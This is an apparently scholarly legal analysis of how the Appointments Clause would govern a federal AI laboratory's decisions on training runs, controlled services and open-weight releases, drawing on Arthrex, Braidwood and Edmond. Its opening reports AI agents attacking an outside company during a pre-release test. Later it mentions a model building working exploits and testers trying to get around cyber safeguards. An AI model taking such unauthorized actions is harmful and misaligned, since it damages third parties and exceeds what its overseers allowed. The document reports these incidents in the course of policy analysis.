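The Hugging Face break-in shows that stopping a run may not undo all its effects. The agents attacked an outside company during a test, before any release, and OpenAI now treats unauthorized actions by a model as a risk during development as well as afterward. A court would probably still distinguish harm from a change in legal rights. The attack would have damaged the company, but the official who approved the test would not have changed the company's rights.

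A federal laboratory could set rules for how its own staff use a model without affecting outsiders' rights. OpenAI set such a rule after deciding on August 7 that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It required monitoring whenever anyone at the company used the model with tools. But if another agency used the laboratory's model to help decide who received a benefit, that agency's decision would have the legal effect, and the official responsible for it would need a valid appointment.

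### Controlled services and restricted access

If the laboratory offered a model through a controlled service, it would contract with customers, so the Director would bind the government and give outsiders some legal rights. The Secretary could still close the service, subject to those contracts, but it would be harder to take back what customers had already obtained. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. A customer who obtained such an attack would keep it after the service closed. Safeguards reduce this risk but do not remove it. When testers tried to get around the restrictions on cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

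Choosing who may use restricted capabilities is the decision most like the one in *Arthrex*. At a federal laboratory, an official would probably judge individual applications against stated criteria. Approval would permit the applicant to use government property in a way that others could not. The Office of Legal Counsel listed both licensing and control over access to government property as governmental powers. If no confirmed officer could review the official's decisions, a court might well apply *Arthrex* directly.

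An applicant refused access would have a weaker claim than Arthrex, which already owned a patent. A user whose access was withdrawn would be closer to Arthrex's position, because the user would lose something the government had granted. In either case, employees could do the processing as long as a properly appointed officer had the power to decide.

### Publishing weights and holding them back

Publishing a model's weights fully commits the executive branch, because a Secretary who later disagrees cannot undo the release. Publication only modestly affects outsiders' legal rights, since a license lets people copy and run the model but imposes no new duties on anyone.

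A challenger could answer that *Arthrex* was about who controls the government's decisions as well as about patent owners. But the obstacle to reversing a decision in *Arthrex* was a statute, while the obstacle to reversing the publication of weights is physical. Courts have not decided whether the two obstacles should count equally.

A developer that shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, can reverse the decision as long as it keeps the weights. Under *Braidwood*, a superior does not need the power to compel a release, so shelving a model would require the least supervision.

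### Who could bring a challenge

The challengers in the main appointments cases had been personally harmed or burdened. The defendants in *Edmond* had criminal convictions, Arthrex lost its patent, and the freight railroads had to change their operations. An open-weights release might not cause anyone the concrete, personal injury that federal courts generally require to bring a lawsuit, because a person who thinks the release is dangerous shares that fear with millions of others.

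Under the railway case, a challenger might not have to wait until an improperly appointed official acts. The government argued that the court should not consider the arbitration provision because nobody had ever used it, and Amtrak and the Railroad Administration had reached agreement without it. Brown answered that the threat of arbitration had still pushed both sides toward compromise in their negotiations. But the railroads were already subject to the standards that came out of those negotiations, and a member of the public worried about a future release would have no similar connection to the laboratory.

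Private developers would be in the best position to sue if the laboratory set rules for them. They might also sue over a release, since a company that sold a similar model could lose customers when the government gave one away. Courts have sometimes let businesses challenge government actions that increase their competition. The company would have to show that the release, rather than another competitor, threatened its sales. A user who lost access to restricted capabilities would have a simpler case.

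Victims of misuse would have the most serious injuries, but their lawsuits would be among the hardest to win. If criminals used a published model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to show that the release made the attack possible, and a ruling on the Director's appointment would not restore its systems.

State governments might also sue. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked for an order barring it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, Asianet Newsable reported. That suit is against a private company. To challenge an appointment at a federal laboratory, a state would have to show how the improperly appointed official's decision had injured it.

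Someone who already had another dispute with the laboratory could perhaps add an appointments claim late. The freight railroads first raised theirs on appeal. Brown agreed to hear it because the government had not objected to the delay and had fully argued the claim itself, and because it was a purely legal claim about the structure of government.

If nobody could sue, the Appointments Clause would still apply, but Congress and the executive branch's own lawyers would have to enforce it. The Office of Legal Counsel addressed its 2025 guidance to the general counsels of federal agencies, who would probably have to advise on the Director's appointment before any court considered the issue.

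### The decisions compared

The table assumes a permanent Director whom the Secretary appoints and can dismiss at will. Every entry in the last column is an inference, because no court has ruled on any of these decisions at a federal AI developer.

| Decision | Does it commit the executive branch? | Does it change outsiders' legal rights or duties? | Can it be undone? | Likely legal treatment (inference) |
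|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or resume a training run | Only partly, if the Secretary can stop it | No | The run can be stopped, but money, time and any outside harm remain | An inferior officer can probably decide |
| Pause a training run | Hardly | No | Yes, at the cost of delay | Employees can probably do it under an officer's rules |
| Use a model internally | Hardly | Not by itself | Use can stop, but its effects may last | An inferior officer can probably set the rules |
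| Offer a controlled service | Yes, through contracts | Customers gain contract rights | The service can close, but customers keep what they obtained | An inferior officer can probably decide if the Secretary can close the service |
| Give or withdraw access to restricted capabilities | Yes, if no superior can review it | Yes, for the user concerned | Access can change, but knowledge remains | Closest to *Arthrex*; a confirmed officer should be able to review it |
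| Publish weights | Yes, permanently | It gives permission to copy but imposes no duties | No | Uncertain if the Director can act before the Secretary can intervene; strongest case for prior review |
| Shelve a release | No | No | Yes, while the developer keeps the weights | Needs the least supervision |
| Set binding standards for private developers | Yes, if no superior can change them | Yes | Future standards can change, but past costs remain | Close to the railway case; an unreviewable final say probably requires a principal officer |

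## What review by a confirmed officer must allow

In arrangement C, the Director's approval takes effect only after a hold period, during which the Secretary can reverse it or send it back. Congress could still write this power so narrowly that the Secretary could hardly use it. She might hear of an approval on the last day of the hold, be unable to act unless someone complained, or have to accept the Director's findings on safety. The Supreme Court's decisions settle only some of these details.

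### What the cases settle

The Secretary would not have to review every approval. In *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court extended the *Arthrex* principle that discretion to review is enough to the medical panel, even though the panel does not decide cases. A Secretary who let every approval stand for years could still be supervising the Director in the constitutional sense, as long as she could have stopped any of them.

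Congress may not take that discretion away. Roberts wrote at the end of *Arthrex* that the Constitution forbids enforcing statutory restrictions that insulate the patent judges' decisions from the Director's supervision (passage reproduced in Jones Day's *Supreme Court Arthrex Decided*, 2021). A challenger could argue that a hold of only a few hours is such a restriction, although the Court has not considered such a time limit.

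There is less legal authority on who must be able to start a review. A convicted defendant or a losing patent owner has a strong reason to ask for one. A release has no losing party, so if the laboratory's statute let the Secretary act only on request, reviews might never happen. She would need the power to start one herself. She would also need to learn of each approval in time to review it, although the Court has not held that a superior is entitled to notice.

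A reviewer may have to defer to the officer below, as the higher military court in *Edmond* did on questions of fact. But the Coast Guard judges also had a superior who could remove them. Congress could perhaps require the Secretary to accept the Director's factual findings in the same way, since she can dismiss the Director.

It would be risky to require the Secretary to accept findings and predictions about what a model can do and how people will use it. A decision to release the model depends almost entirely on them, so the Secretary would have little left to review.

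The Court also has not specified what evidence the reviewer must see. If outside researchers found a way around an AI model's safeguards during the hold, for example, a rule limiting the Secretary to the evidence the Director had used would keep her from considering their discovery.

### Director review at the Patent Office

On June 29, 2021, eight days after the *Arthrex* ruling, the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) started an interim process to implement it. USPTO's *Rules Governing Director Review of Patent Trial and Appeal Board Decisions* (2024) later put the main features of that process into a regulation.

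Under the regulation, a party can ask the Director to review the Board's final decision, or its decision to open or refuse to open a case. The party may request this review or a rehearing by the original panel, but not both, and may not introduce new evidence unless the Director allows it. Third parties cannot request a review, and may write to the office about one only if the Director invites them.

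The Director can also start a review without a request, normally within 21 days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing. Parties have 30 days to request a rehearing of a final decision, so the Director usually has about 51 days in all. The Board's decision becomes the office's final decision if the Director denies a request for review, or if nobody requests a review and the Director does not start one.

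Four organizations that commented on the draft regulation asked for fixed standards of review, with proposals ranging from deciding every issue afresh to deferring on questions of fact. Two asked for deadlines. USPTO declined, explaining that *Arthrex* does not prescribe how the Director conducts a review and that some requests need more time than others. The Director therefore remains free to decide how far to defer to the judges. The regulation requires the Director to give reasons after granting a review, but not after denying one.

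By August 1, 2024, the office had received 382 valid requests and closed 369. It granted 24 of those, or about 6.5 percent, denied 337, and sent two to a delegated panel. The parties withdrew the other six. The office also started 36 reviews without a request. As in *Edmond*, a low rate of review does not make the judges principal officers.

The process is slow by the standards of AI development. According to an analysis on the legal website JD Supra, up to July 15, 2024, the Director took an average of 50.7 days to deny or dismiss a request and 63 days to grant one. The longest wait was 189 days. Granting a request only opens the review, and finishing it can take much longer. USPTO's list of reviews shows one involving TikTok that lasted from June 2025 to March 2026, and another, involving Samsung, that ended eight days after it started in May 2026.

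Directors have used the power very differently. In October 2025, Director John Squires took back the decisions on whether to open cases, which he had delegated to his deputy, according to IPWatchdog's *Squires Takes Over All IPR Institution Decisions in Memo to PTAB Judges* (2025). Most of the reviews on the office's list that ended in the first half of 2026 canceled an earlier decision to open a case.

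Squires's first review was also one of his most controversial, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Board had already issued its final decision in a dispute over a lottery ticket patent. Squires found the challenger's expert unreliable, withdrew the decision to open the case and ended it without asking the Board to reconsider. He also declared that his ruling was not a final written decision, signaling that it could not be appealed.

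A Secretary with equally broad power over an AI laboratory could reject a well-supported safety judgment, and the Appointments Clause would not prevent it. One commenter on the patent regulation warned that involving the Director would politicize patents and take too much of the Director's time.

### Delegating the review

That commenter wanted the Director to hand nearly all reviews to a separate office. USPTO refused to require this, but its regulation lets the Director delegate any review, on any conditions the Director sets. USPTO's *Delegated Rehearing Panel* describes the body the agency created for this purpose in July 2023.

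The panel can itself change the Board's final decisions, as it did in May 2026, about six weeks after Squires had sent it the case. The office sets out the details of delegation in guidance on its website, and it revised that guidance twice in March 2025, as the law firm McGuireWoods points out. A new Director can therefore change how delegation works without a new regulation.

The Federal Circuit considered delegation in 2022, when *Arthrex* returned to it. Arthrex had asked for the review it had won in the Supreme Court, but the posts of Director and Deputy Director were both vacant. Drew Hirshfeld, the Commissioner for Patents, was carrying out the Director's duties under a standing order and denied the request. Because the Senate had not confirmed Hirshfeld, Arthrex complained that it still had no decision from a properly appointed officer.

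The Federal Circuit ruled against Arthrex. Relying on *Eaton*, the case about the vice-consul, it held that an inferior officer could temporarily do a principal officer's work. It also held that the federal law on filling vacancies did not bar Hirshfeld from conducting these reviews, because that law restricts only duties an officer cannot delegate, and the Director could delegate them.

The 2022 decision does not show that a Secretary could permanently hand review of AI releases to an unconfirmed deputy. *Braidwood* somewhat supports delegation, because Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the Secretary could require that "he or his designee" approve each medical grade. But Kavanaugh did not discuss who the designee could be. Delegation would be much safer if the Secretary could take back any review before the approval took effect.

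The Secretary should not delegate these reviews to the laboratory's Director, because the Director would then be reviewing his own approvals and the result would be close to arrangement B.

### If the reviewer does nothing

A statute can let a subordinate's decision take effect unless a superior stops it, or only after a superior adopts it. Federal health insurance law contains examples of both. A grade of A or B from the medical panel in *Braidwood* binds insurers after the interval unless the Secretary intervenes. Insurers must also follow vaccine recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, but under a federal regulation, 45 CFR 147.130, a recommendation is not "considered in effect" until the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has adopted it.

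The Supreme Court discussed both systems in *Braidwood* and did not suggest that the Constitution requires a superior to adopt each decision. In *Edmond*, too, most decisions could stand without a superior reviewing them. The laboratory's statute would therefore not be invalid merely because it let a release go ahead when the Secretary said nothing.

The choice affects who takes responsibility. If approvals take effect unless the Secretary stops them, she may allow a release that she never considered. The public can still blame her for failing to act, but she can reply that the Director decided. If approvals need her signature, every release will have a confirmed officer's name on it. But she could then block a release indefinitely without explaining why, so Congress might want to require her to answer in writing by a certain date, with the model staying unpublished until she does.

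If the Director pauses a training run or closes a service because of a safety problem, the decision should take effect at once, so neither system suits it. Under *Braidwood*, inaction needs less supervision, and the Secretary can always have the run or service restarted.

### Reactor licenses

Nuclear reactor licensing is a useful comparison because confirmed officers can review technical experts' decisions about dangerous equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. Its staff assess license applications. If someone contests a license, an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, holds a hearing and decides the disputed issues. A party can ask the Commission to review the decision, and the Commission can also review it on its own initiative, normally within 120 days.

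The license does not have to wait for this review. Under the Commission's rules (10 CFR 2.340), a board's decision authorizing a reactor license generally takes effect immediately unless the board finds good cause for delay. The agency must then issue the license within 10 days if it has made the other necessary findings, even if a request for review is pending. An opponent can ask for a stay to suspend the decision. The Commission considers, among other things, whether the opponent would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the Commission's rules, with final versions due within 18 months, so these details may have changed.

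The Commission was more cautious after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when it suspended the rule on immediate effect. Under the rules that followed, a board's decision could allow an operator to load fuel and test a reactor at up to 5 percent of its rated power, but the operator could not exceed that level until the Commission had considered the case. The Commission later dropped this requirement. A federal AI laboratory could similarly let a small group of testers use a model immediately while the Secretary considered a wider release.

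Review after a license takes effect can work for reactors because building and testing a plant takes a long time, and the Commission can suspend the license during that time. The Secretary could likewise shut down a controlled AI service after a late review, but she could not recall open weights.

Congress has also allowed some reactor decisions to take effect sooner because they carry less risk. Under a 1983 law, a change to an operating license can take effect before a requested hearing if the agency finds that the change involves "no significant hazards consideration". A statute for the laboratory could likewise exempt minor model updates from the hold. But whoever decided which updates were minor would control what the Secretary had a chance to review, so she would need to be able to overrule that decision too.

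### A 14-day hold

Suppose the Director approves the publication of a model's weights on day 0, and the statute provides a 14-day hold, a figure invented for this example. That day, the Director sends the Secretary the approval, the safety tests and any objections from the laboratory's staff. The Secretary asks evaluators outside the laboratory to repeat the tests with the most worrying results. They start on day 2 and report on day 12, which leaves her two days to read the report, question the Director and decide.

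| Situation at the end of day 14 | Approval takes effect unless stopped | Approval has no effect until adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretary has approved the release | The laboratory publishes the weights | The laboratory publishes the weights |
| The Secretary has reversed the approval | The weights stay private | The weights stay private |
| The evaluators are late and the Secretary is undecided | The laboratory publishes the weights, unless she has sent the approval back | The weights stay private while she waits |
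| The Director did not tell the Secretary until day 13, and she has not acted | The laboratory publishes the weights | The weights stay private |
| The Secretary has not looked at the approval | The laboratory publishes the weights | The weights stay private, perhaps indefinitely |

The outcomes differ only if the Secretary has not acted. Arrangement C as described follows the middle column, because the approval takes effect if she does nothing. Its most useful protection against a lack of time is her power to return an approval. If the evaluators were late, she could return it on day 14 and require the Director to resubmit it with their results, which would start a new hold.

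The Patent Office's average pace would be far too slow for this system. If the Secretary took 63 days to decide that an approval deserved a review, the weights would already have been public for 49 days. She could still switch off a controlled service on day 63. If an open-weights release needed her adoption, the model would stay private during the delay.

### How long the hold should be

The one-year interval in *Braidwood* would be a very long time at a frontier AI developer. The research organization Epoch AI found that the lead on its capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, changed hands after a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change hands about seven times during a one-year hold. A 14-day hold would last less than a third as long as a typical lead.

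Epoch AI's figure is evidence of how quickly a model can lose its advantage, but Congress cannot infer from it how long a careful review takes. A hold on publishing weights would also harm the laboratory less than this comparison suggests, because the laboratory could still use the model internally, train its successor, and perhaps offer the model through a controlled service.

The Secretary in arrangement C can reverse an approval with a single order, so she needs enough time to understand the decision, but not to recruit a new Director. A challenger could still argue that two weeks is too short for real supervision, and quote Kavanaugh's remark that the Secretary of Health and Human Services had "plenty of time" to act. But Kavanaugh was describing a slower method, replacing panel members who refused to withdraw a grade.

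The Court has not said what the minimum would be. A statute that set a 14-day hold but let the Secretary extend it by written order would be easier to defend than one with a fixed limit, because a court would not have to decide whether 14 days was enough for every model.

Congress could also make the hold longer when a decision is harder to undo. In June 2026 the Patent Office gave parties 30 days instead of 14 to ask for Director review of a decision to open a case (USPTO, 2026). It may allow even more time in exceptional circumstances if the trial "has not progressed meaningfully" (Cavanaugh, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2026, in *PTAB/USPTO Update*). By the same logic, the Secretary could review a controlled service after its launch but would need a longer review period before an open-weights release.

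### A reviewer who depends on the laboratory's experts

Even with enough time, the Secretary might have no independent source of information. She is unlikely to be an AI researcher, and the people best able to explain a safety test might all work for the Director. If the laboratory chose the tests, ran them and summarized the results, she might never learn of a reason to use her power to reverse an approval.

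A court would probably still treat her as the Director's supervisor. The test in the appointments cases is whether a superior has the authority to stop a subordinate, and in *Braidwood* the Supreme Court did not consider whether the Secretary of Health and Human Services had his own doctors to check the panel's work. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a fair-hearing case, the Court held that the official who decides a case must consider the evidence but may have assistants sift and analyze it. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court held that the parties should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision. Judges would therefore be reluctant to examine how well a Secretary had understood a safety report.

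The purpose of supervision supports a stricter view. In *Arthrex*, Chief Justice Roberts wanted an accountable officer to take responsibility for a transparent decision. If the Secretary signed whatever the laboratory sent her, she would be formally responsible, but the Director would actually make the decision. The problem would be worse if the laboratory left out an unfavorable result, because the Secretary could not correct a mistake she had no way to discover.

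The Patent Office reduces this problem with an advisory committee of at least 11 people from different parts of the office. The judges who decided a case and anyone who examined the patent cannot take part in its review, so the advisers are not defending their own decision, though they work for the same office as the judges. The office says the committee's recommendation either states a consensus or records the members' differing views. The Director also receives the decision and the evidence, and can consult other staff who have no conflict of interest.

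Reactor licensing separates the roles further. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, has traditionally reported on applications to build and operate reactors. Staff who argued one side of a contested case generally cannot advise the Commission privately on how to decide it.

For a federal AI laboratory, the Secretary could employ a small group of evaluators who do not report to the Director. They would need access to the model itself as well as the laboratory's reports, and they should be able to speak to researchers without the Director present. The Appointments Clause does not appear to require these measures, but they would help the government answer a judge who suspected that the Secretary's review was only a formality.

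### The Director in arrangement C

The Director in arrangement C is very probably an inferior officer, because the Secretary can dismiss the Director at will and reverse an approval before it takes effect. The Court found both kinds of control in *Braidwood*. This conclusion is an inference, but it extends the existing cases much less than any defense of arrangement A or B would.

It depends on the Secretary being able to use her power. The statute should require the Director to notify her when the hold begins, give her the full record and any new evidence, and let her reach her own view of the facts. She should also be able to extend the hold. If Congress denied her all of this, she might have little more control than in arrangement B, and the government would again have to rely on the power to dismiss.

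For training runs and controlled services, a short hold that ends automatically should be enough, because the Secretary can still stop the run or close the service if she misses the deadline. It would probably be enough for open weights too, but a challenger could argue that an irreversible decision had taken effect before any confirmed officer had considered it. Congress could remove that argument by providing that an open-weights approval has no effect until the Secretary adopts it. The Director would then recommend release, and the Secretary would make the final decision.

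If Congress did not do this, the Secretary might be able to issue a regulation requiring her own written consent, as *Braidwood* would allow for the medical panel's grades.

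## Who can hold the final say

In arrangement C, the Secretary can overrule the Director of the federal AI laboratory, and only the President can overrule the Secretary. In arrangement D, a White House coordinator whom the President appoints without Senate confirmation has the final say. The President can dismiss the coordinator at any time and reverse any of the coordinator's decisions, but the coordinator would still be a principal officer under the Supreme Court's definition.

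### A superior below the President

In *Edmond*, the Supreme Court defined an inferior officer as someone with a superior, meaning a higher-ranking officer "below the President". The Court restated the test in *Arthrex* (2021) as whether an officer has a superior "other than the President", and used the same words in *Braidwood*.

Supervision by the President cannot make an officer inferior, because he supervises every executive officer. If it could, the Secretary of State would be an inferior officer, and Congress could let the President choose his whole Cabinet without a Senate vote. In *Braidwood* the Supreme Court wrote that principal officers include at least the department heads, "who report directly to the President." The President can dismiss the Secretary of Defense, who is a principal officer, at will and order him to change a decision, so the same powers over a coordinator cannot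 make the coordinator inferior.

This also limits how far the government can rely on *Braidwood*'s remark that the challengers could not name a principal officer removable at will by "someone other than the President". The remark applies to a Director whom the Secretary can dismiss, but not to a coordinator whom only the President can dismiss.

*Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 decision on the Federal Trade Commission, does not help the coordinator either. A commentary on the legal website Lawfare explains that after *Slaughter* the President can remove principal officers, while an inferior officer is by definition subordinate to a principal officer who can override him. Because the President now controls nearly all executive officers, that control cannot distinguish principal officers from inferior ones.

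The best authority on the other side is in Thomas's *Arthrex* dissent. Under the broadest founding-era view he described, Congress could let the President alone appoint the coordinator. But Thomas did not adopt that view, and in the main part of his dissent he relied on the patent judges having two superiors "below the President".

None of the officers in *Edmond*, *Arthrex* and *Braidwood* answered only to the President, so the Court has stated this part of the definition without having to rely on it. But a court that dropped it would need another reason why Cabinet secretaries require Senate confirmation.

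### Principal officers and confirmed officers

The Court has been less consistent about who the superior must be. *Edmond* required only supervision by Senate-confirmed officers, but in *Arthrex* Roberts reserved the final decision to someone "properly appointed to a principal office". These requirements differ because a confirmed officer can still be an inferior one. An Under Secretary, for example, may be confirmed by the Senate and still work for a Secretary.

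The same opinions describe the required supervisor both as a Senate-confirmed officer and as a principal officer. In *Arthrex*, the Supreme Court first said that a confirmed officer must direct and supervise the work of unconfirmed ones, and later objected that "no principal officer at any level" supervised the patent judges' decisions. In *Braidwood*, the Court started from *Edmond*'s version, which refers to confirmed officers, then asked whether an officer can make a final decision without review "by a principal officer". The Congressional Research Service read *Arthrex* as reserving final decisions in such proceedings to principal officers whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms.

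The Court cured the defect in *Arthrex* by letting the Director of the Patent and Trademark Office review the patent judges' decisions, and the official summary calls this review "by a principal officer". But the Director is also an Under Secretary of Commerce, and Justice Thomas pointed out that the agency is by statute "subject to the policy direction of the Secretary of Commerce." If every officer with a superior below the President is inferior, the Court may have given the final decision to an inferior officer.

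One explanation is that the Director is a principal officer because the Secretary directs policy but does not decide patent cases. Congress has sometimes put an office inside a department and kept the Secretary out of its work. *Doolin Sec. Sav. Bank, F.S.B. v. Office of Thrift Supervision* describes one such office, a regulator of savings institutions within the Treasury. The law barred the Secretary of the Treasury from intervening in matters before the regulator, even though its director was nominally his subordinate.

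The other explanation is that any Senate-confirmed officer can hold the final say. The President and Senate have chosen such an officer in the way the Constitution requires for principal officers, so a challenger would have trouble saying what was wrong with the appointment.

Choosing between these explanations would rarely change the result for the federal AI laboratory. A statute might let a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary review the Director's approvals. If the Secretary could overrule her, a principal officer would have the final say. If the statute barred the Secretary from intervening, her only superior on releases would be the President. That would probably make her a principal officer, but she would already have been appointed the way principal officers must be.

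The risk is greatest when the statute is vague. If the Secretary could set policy for the Under Secretary but it was unclear whether the Secretary could reverse a particular release, a challenger could argue that an inferior officer had made the final decision. That argument would probably fail, because the Court accepted the Patent Office Director, who is in much the same position, as the final decision-maker. Congress could rule out the argument by adding a sentence that lets the Secretary reverse the Under Secretary's decisions.

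### A Secretary with new duties

The simplest option is to give the final decision to an existing Secretary. But the Senate would have confirmed her before the laboratory existed, for a job that did not include approving the release of AI models. Whether she would need a second confirmation depends mainly on two cases.

The first is *Shoemaker v. United States* (1893), about a commission Congress set up to acquire land for Rock Creek Park in Washington. The President appointed three members with the Senate's consent, and the statute gave the other two seats to the Army's Chief of Engineers and to the engineer who served as a commissioner of the District of Columbia. Landowners objected that Congress had appointed these two itself, which the Appointments Clause does not allow.

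The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress may add duties to an existing office without requiring the President to nominate the officeholder again. It also observed that the two engineers' new duties, planning a park, were "germane" (closely related) to their old ones.

In *Weiss v. United States* (1994), two Marines convicted by courts-martial argued that military officers needed a second appointment to become judges. The President had already appointed the judges in their cases as commissioned officers with the Senate's consent, and the senior lawyer of each service had then assigned them to judicial work.

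Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that military officers did not need a second appointment to serve as judges. Congress had required separate appointments for some military posts, such as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but not for judges. He explained *Shoemaker*'s concern with related duties as a safeguard against Congress choosing a particular person for a new office while claiming only to add duties to an old one. Military judges did not raise that concern, because Congress had allowed them to be chosen from a large number of officers. Even if the duties had to be related, Rehnquist thought they were, since all military officers help maintain discipline.

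Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result but thought the Constitution always required the new duties to be related to the old office. Otherwise the Senate could confirm someone for one job and find that person doing another.

A statute that gave the final decision to the Secretary of Energy would probably satisfy Scalia's stricter view. The Department of Energy runs large computing centers and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so approving training runs would be close to its existing work. The Secretary of Commerce would also be reasonable, because that department already evaluates AI models. It would be harder to defend choosing a secretary whose department's work is less closely related, such as the Secretary of Agriculture.

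The danger would be greater if Congress created a separate post, such as Administrator of the AI Laboratory, and gave it to whoever was then serving as a particular Under Secretary. Because there would be only one possible candidate, a court could find that Congress had made the appointment. The Sanders-Casar bill proposes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would need a new Secretary and therefore a new confirmation.

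### The President as decision-maker

Congress could assign the final decision to the President. He is elected, so the Appointments Clause does not govern his selection, and nobody in the executive branch outranks him.

But the President could hardly study every training run himself. Section 301 of title 3 of the United States Code lets him delegate functions that a law gives him, but only to the head of a department or agency in the executive branch, or to one of its officials whose appointment requires the Senate's consent. He must make the delegation in writing and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He may attach conditions and may cancel the delegation at any time, and he remains responsible for what the official does.

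A White House coordinator is in neither group unless he also holds another office. The President's lawyers could cite section 302, which preserves any inherent right the President may have to delegate his functions. That might answer an objection based on section 301, but the Appointments Clause would still apply to whoever received the power.

The same limit applies to agency heads. Section 301 does not expressly require the head of an agency to be confirmed. If Congress created a small AI agency and let the President alone appoint its head, the President could perhaps delegate the approval of releases to that person under the statute. But the head would have no superior except the President, so the delegation would raise the same constitutional problem as arrangement D.

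The President can still use the coordinator as an adviser. The coordinator could collect the safety tests, meet the laboratory's experts and recommend a decision, but the President would decide. The public would know whom to blame, although a President who approved dozens of releases a year would be relying heavily on an adviser the Senate had never questioned.

Naming the President would also make the decision harder to challenge in court. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal decisions. Challengers could still bring a constitutional claim, but a claim that the President had ignored a safety report would be much weaker than the same claim against a Secretary.

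### A commission at the head of an agency

Congress could also give the final decision to several people. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the case about the accounting board, the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission was a "department" under the Appointments Clause because it was part of the executive branch but not of any other body within it. The Court also held that the commissioners together were the department's head, rejecting the challengers' arguments that a group could not be the head or that only the chairman could be. It noted that the Clause also lets courts make appointments, and courts often have several judges.

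A federal AI commission could therefore run the laboratory, vote on releases and appoint a Director as an inferior officer. The President would have to nominate each commissioner and the Senate would have to confirm them, since they would have no superior except the President. To appoint the Director, the commission would also have to be outside every department. If Congress placed it under the Secretary of Commerce, it could not appoint any officers, although confirmed members could still vote on releases.

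If the President nominated and the Senate confirmed the experts in arrangement A, the problem the Court identified in *Arthrex* would largely disappear, even though nobody could review their decisions.

The AI commissioners might not be as independent as Congress wanted. The Supreme Court observed in *Braidwood* that when Congress creates an independent agency, it generally expressly protects the leaders from dismissal and usually requires Senate confirmation. *Slaughter* has now made that protection hard to defend for a body with broad executive power. The President could probably dismiss commissioners who refused to approve a release, although their replacements would need Senate confirmation.

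One practical advantage of a commission over a single Secretary or Administrator is that if a member left, the others could keep voting as long as they met the statute's quorum. But they might disagree for weeks about a model, so Congress would need to say what happens when the vote is tied. Treating a tie as a refusal would be safer, because the commission could vote again later.

### A chief executive chosen by a board

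Private AI companies usually have a board that chooses a chief executive. A federal laboratory could copy this structure by organizing as a government corporation. The Constitution would allow this under some conditions, and Amtrak and the Postal Service illustrate the difficulties.

Justice Samuel Alito discussed Amtrak's president in a separate opinion in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), an earlier stage of the railway case. Amtrak's board then had nine members: the Secretary of Transportation, seven others whom the President had appointed with the Senate's consent, and Amtrak's president, whom those eight chose.

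Alito thought this arrangement was constitutionally doubtful. He reasoned that the board was acting as an agency head because it helped write standards that affected the freight railroads, and that agency heads are principal officers who must be confirmed by the Senate. If that applies to each member of a board, the other members cannot appoint a fellow member. He also wrote that no final rule should appear in the Federal Register unless a presidential appointee had at least approved it. No other Justice joined his opinion, and the Court did not decide the question.

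The Postal Service has a similar structure. The President appoints up to nine Governors with the Senate's consent, and the Governors appoint the Postmaster General, who joins them on the Board of Governors. In *Silver v. United States Postal Service* (1991), the Ninth Circuit upheld this arrangement, holding that the Postmaster General and his deputy were inferior officers because the Governors supervised and could dismiss them.

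*Silver* is six years older than *Edmond*, but its emphasis on supervision remains sound and is easy to reconcile with much of Alito's opinion. A chief executive who carries out the board's decisions has a superior. The difficulty arises when he also votes on the board as an equal, because his vote could decide a matter on which the confirmed members are divided.

Suppose four directors of an AI corporation wanted to publish a model's weights and four did not. If the chief executive had the ninth vote, someone the Senate had not confirmed would decide. Congress could avoid this by keeping the chief executive off the board or by letting him attend without a vote.

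The board would also need the power to overrule the chief executive before an open-weights release. If the corporation's bylaws left releases entirely to him, he would be in nearly the same position as the Director in arrangement B, with a board in place of the Secretary. If the corporation belonged to a department, its board would not be a department head, so the Secretary would have to appoint him instead.

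The Secretary or board could probably have a panel of AI researchers draw up a shortlist of candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* explains that handing over the whole power of appointment might violate the Clause, but that others may be able to vet and help select candidates if the proper authority makes the final choice.

If the government bought an existing developer, it would inherit a board chosen by shareholders or earlier directors. Once those directors exercised federal power with only the President above them, they would need to be nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate.

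### How Congress divided control of the atomic bomb

Congress dealt with a comparable problem after the Second World War, when the Army owned the plants and laboratories that had built the first atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred these facilities to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made the federal government the owner of nearly all the material from which a bomb could be made.

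The President appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A general manager ran the organization day to day under the Commission's direction. The President also appointed him with the Senate's consent, though the Commission could recommend a candidate. The general manager had superiors below the President, so under *Edmond* he would probably count as an inferior officer. Congress at first required Senate confirmation anyway, but by the time it replaced the Act in 1954, it had let the Commission choose and dismiss the general manager itself.

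The President had the final say on weapons. The Commission could produce atomic bombs only with his "express consent and direction", which it had to obtain at least once a year. The President could also order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. If the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy thought the Commission was harming national defense, he could take the dispute to the President, whose decision was final.

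Congress could use the same division for AI. A confirmed commission could run the laboratory and approve ordinary training runs, while the President kept the decision on the largest runs or on publishing the weights of the most capable models. Annual consent would suit a plan for how much computing power to use, but it would suit releases poorly, because a laboratory might finish several models between one consent and the next, and nobody could judge a model's safety before it existed.

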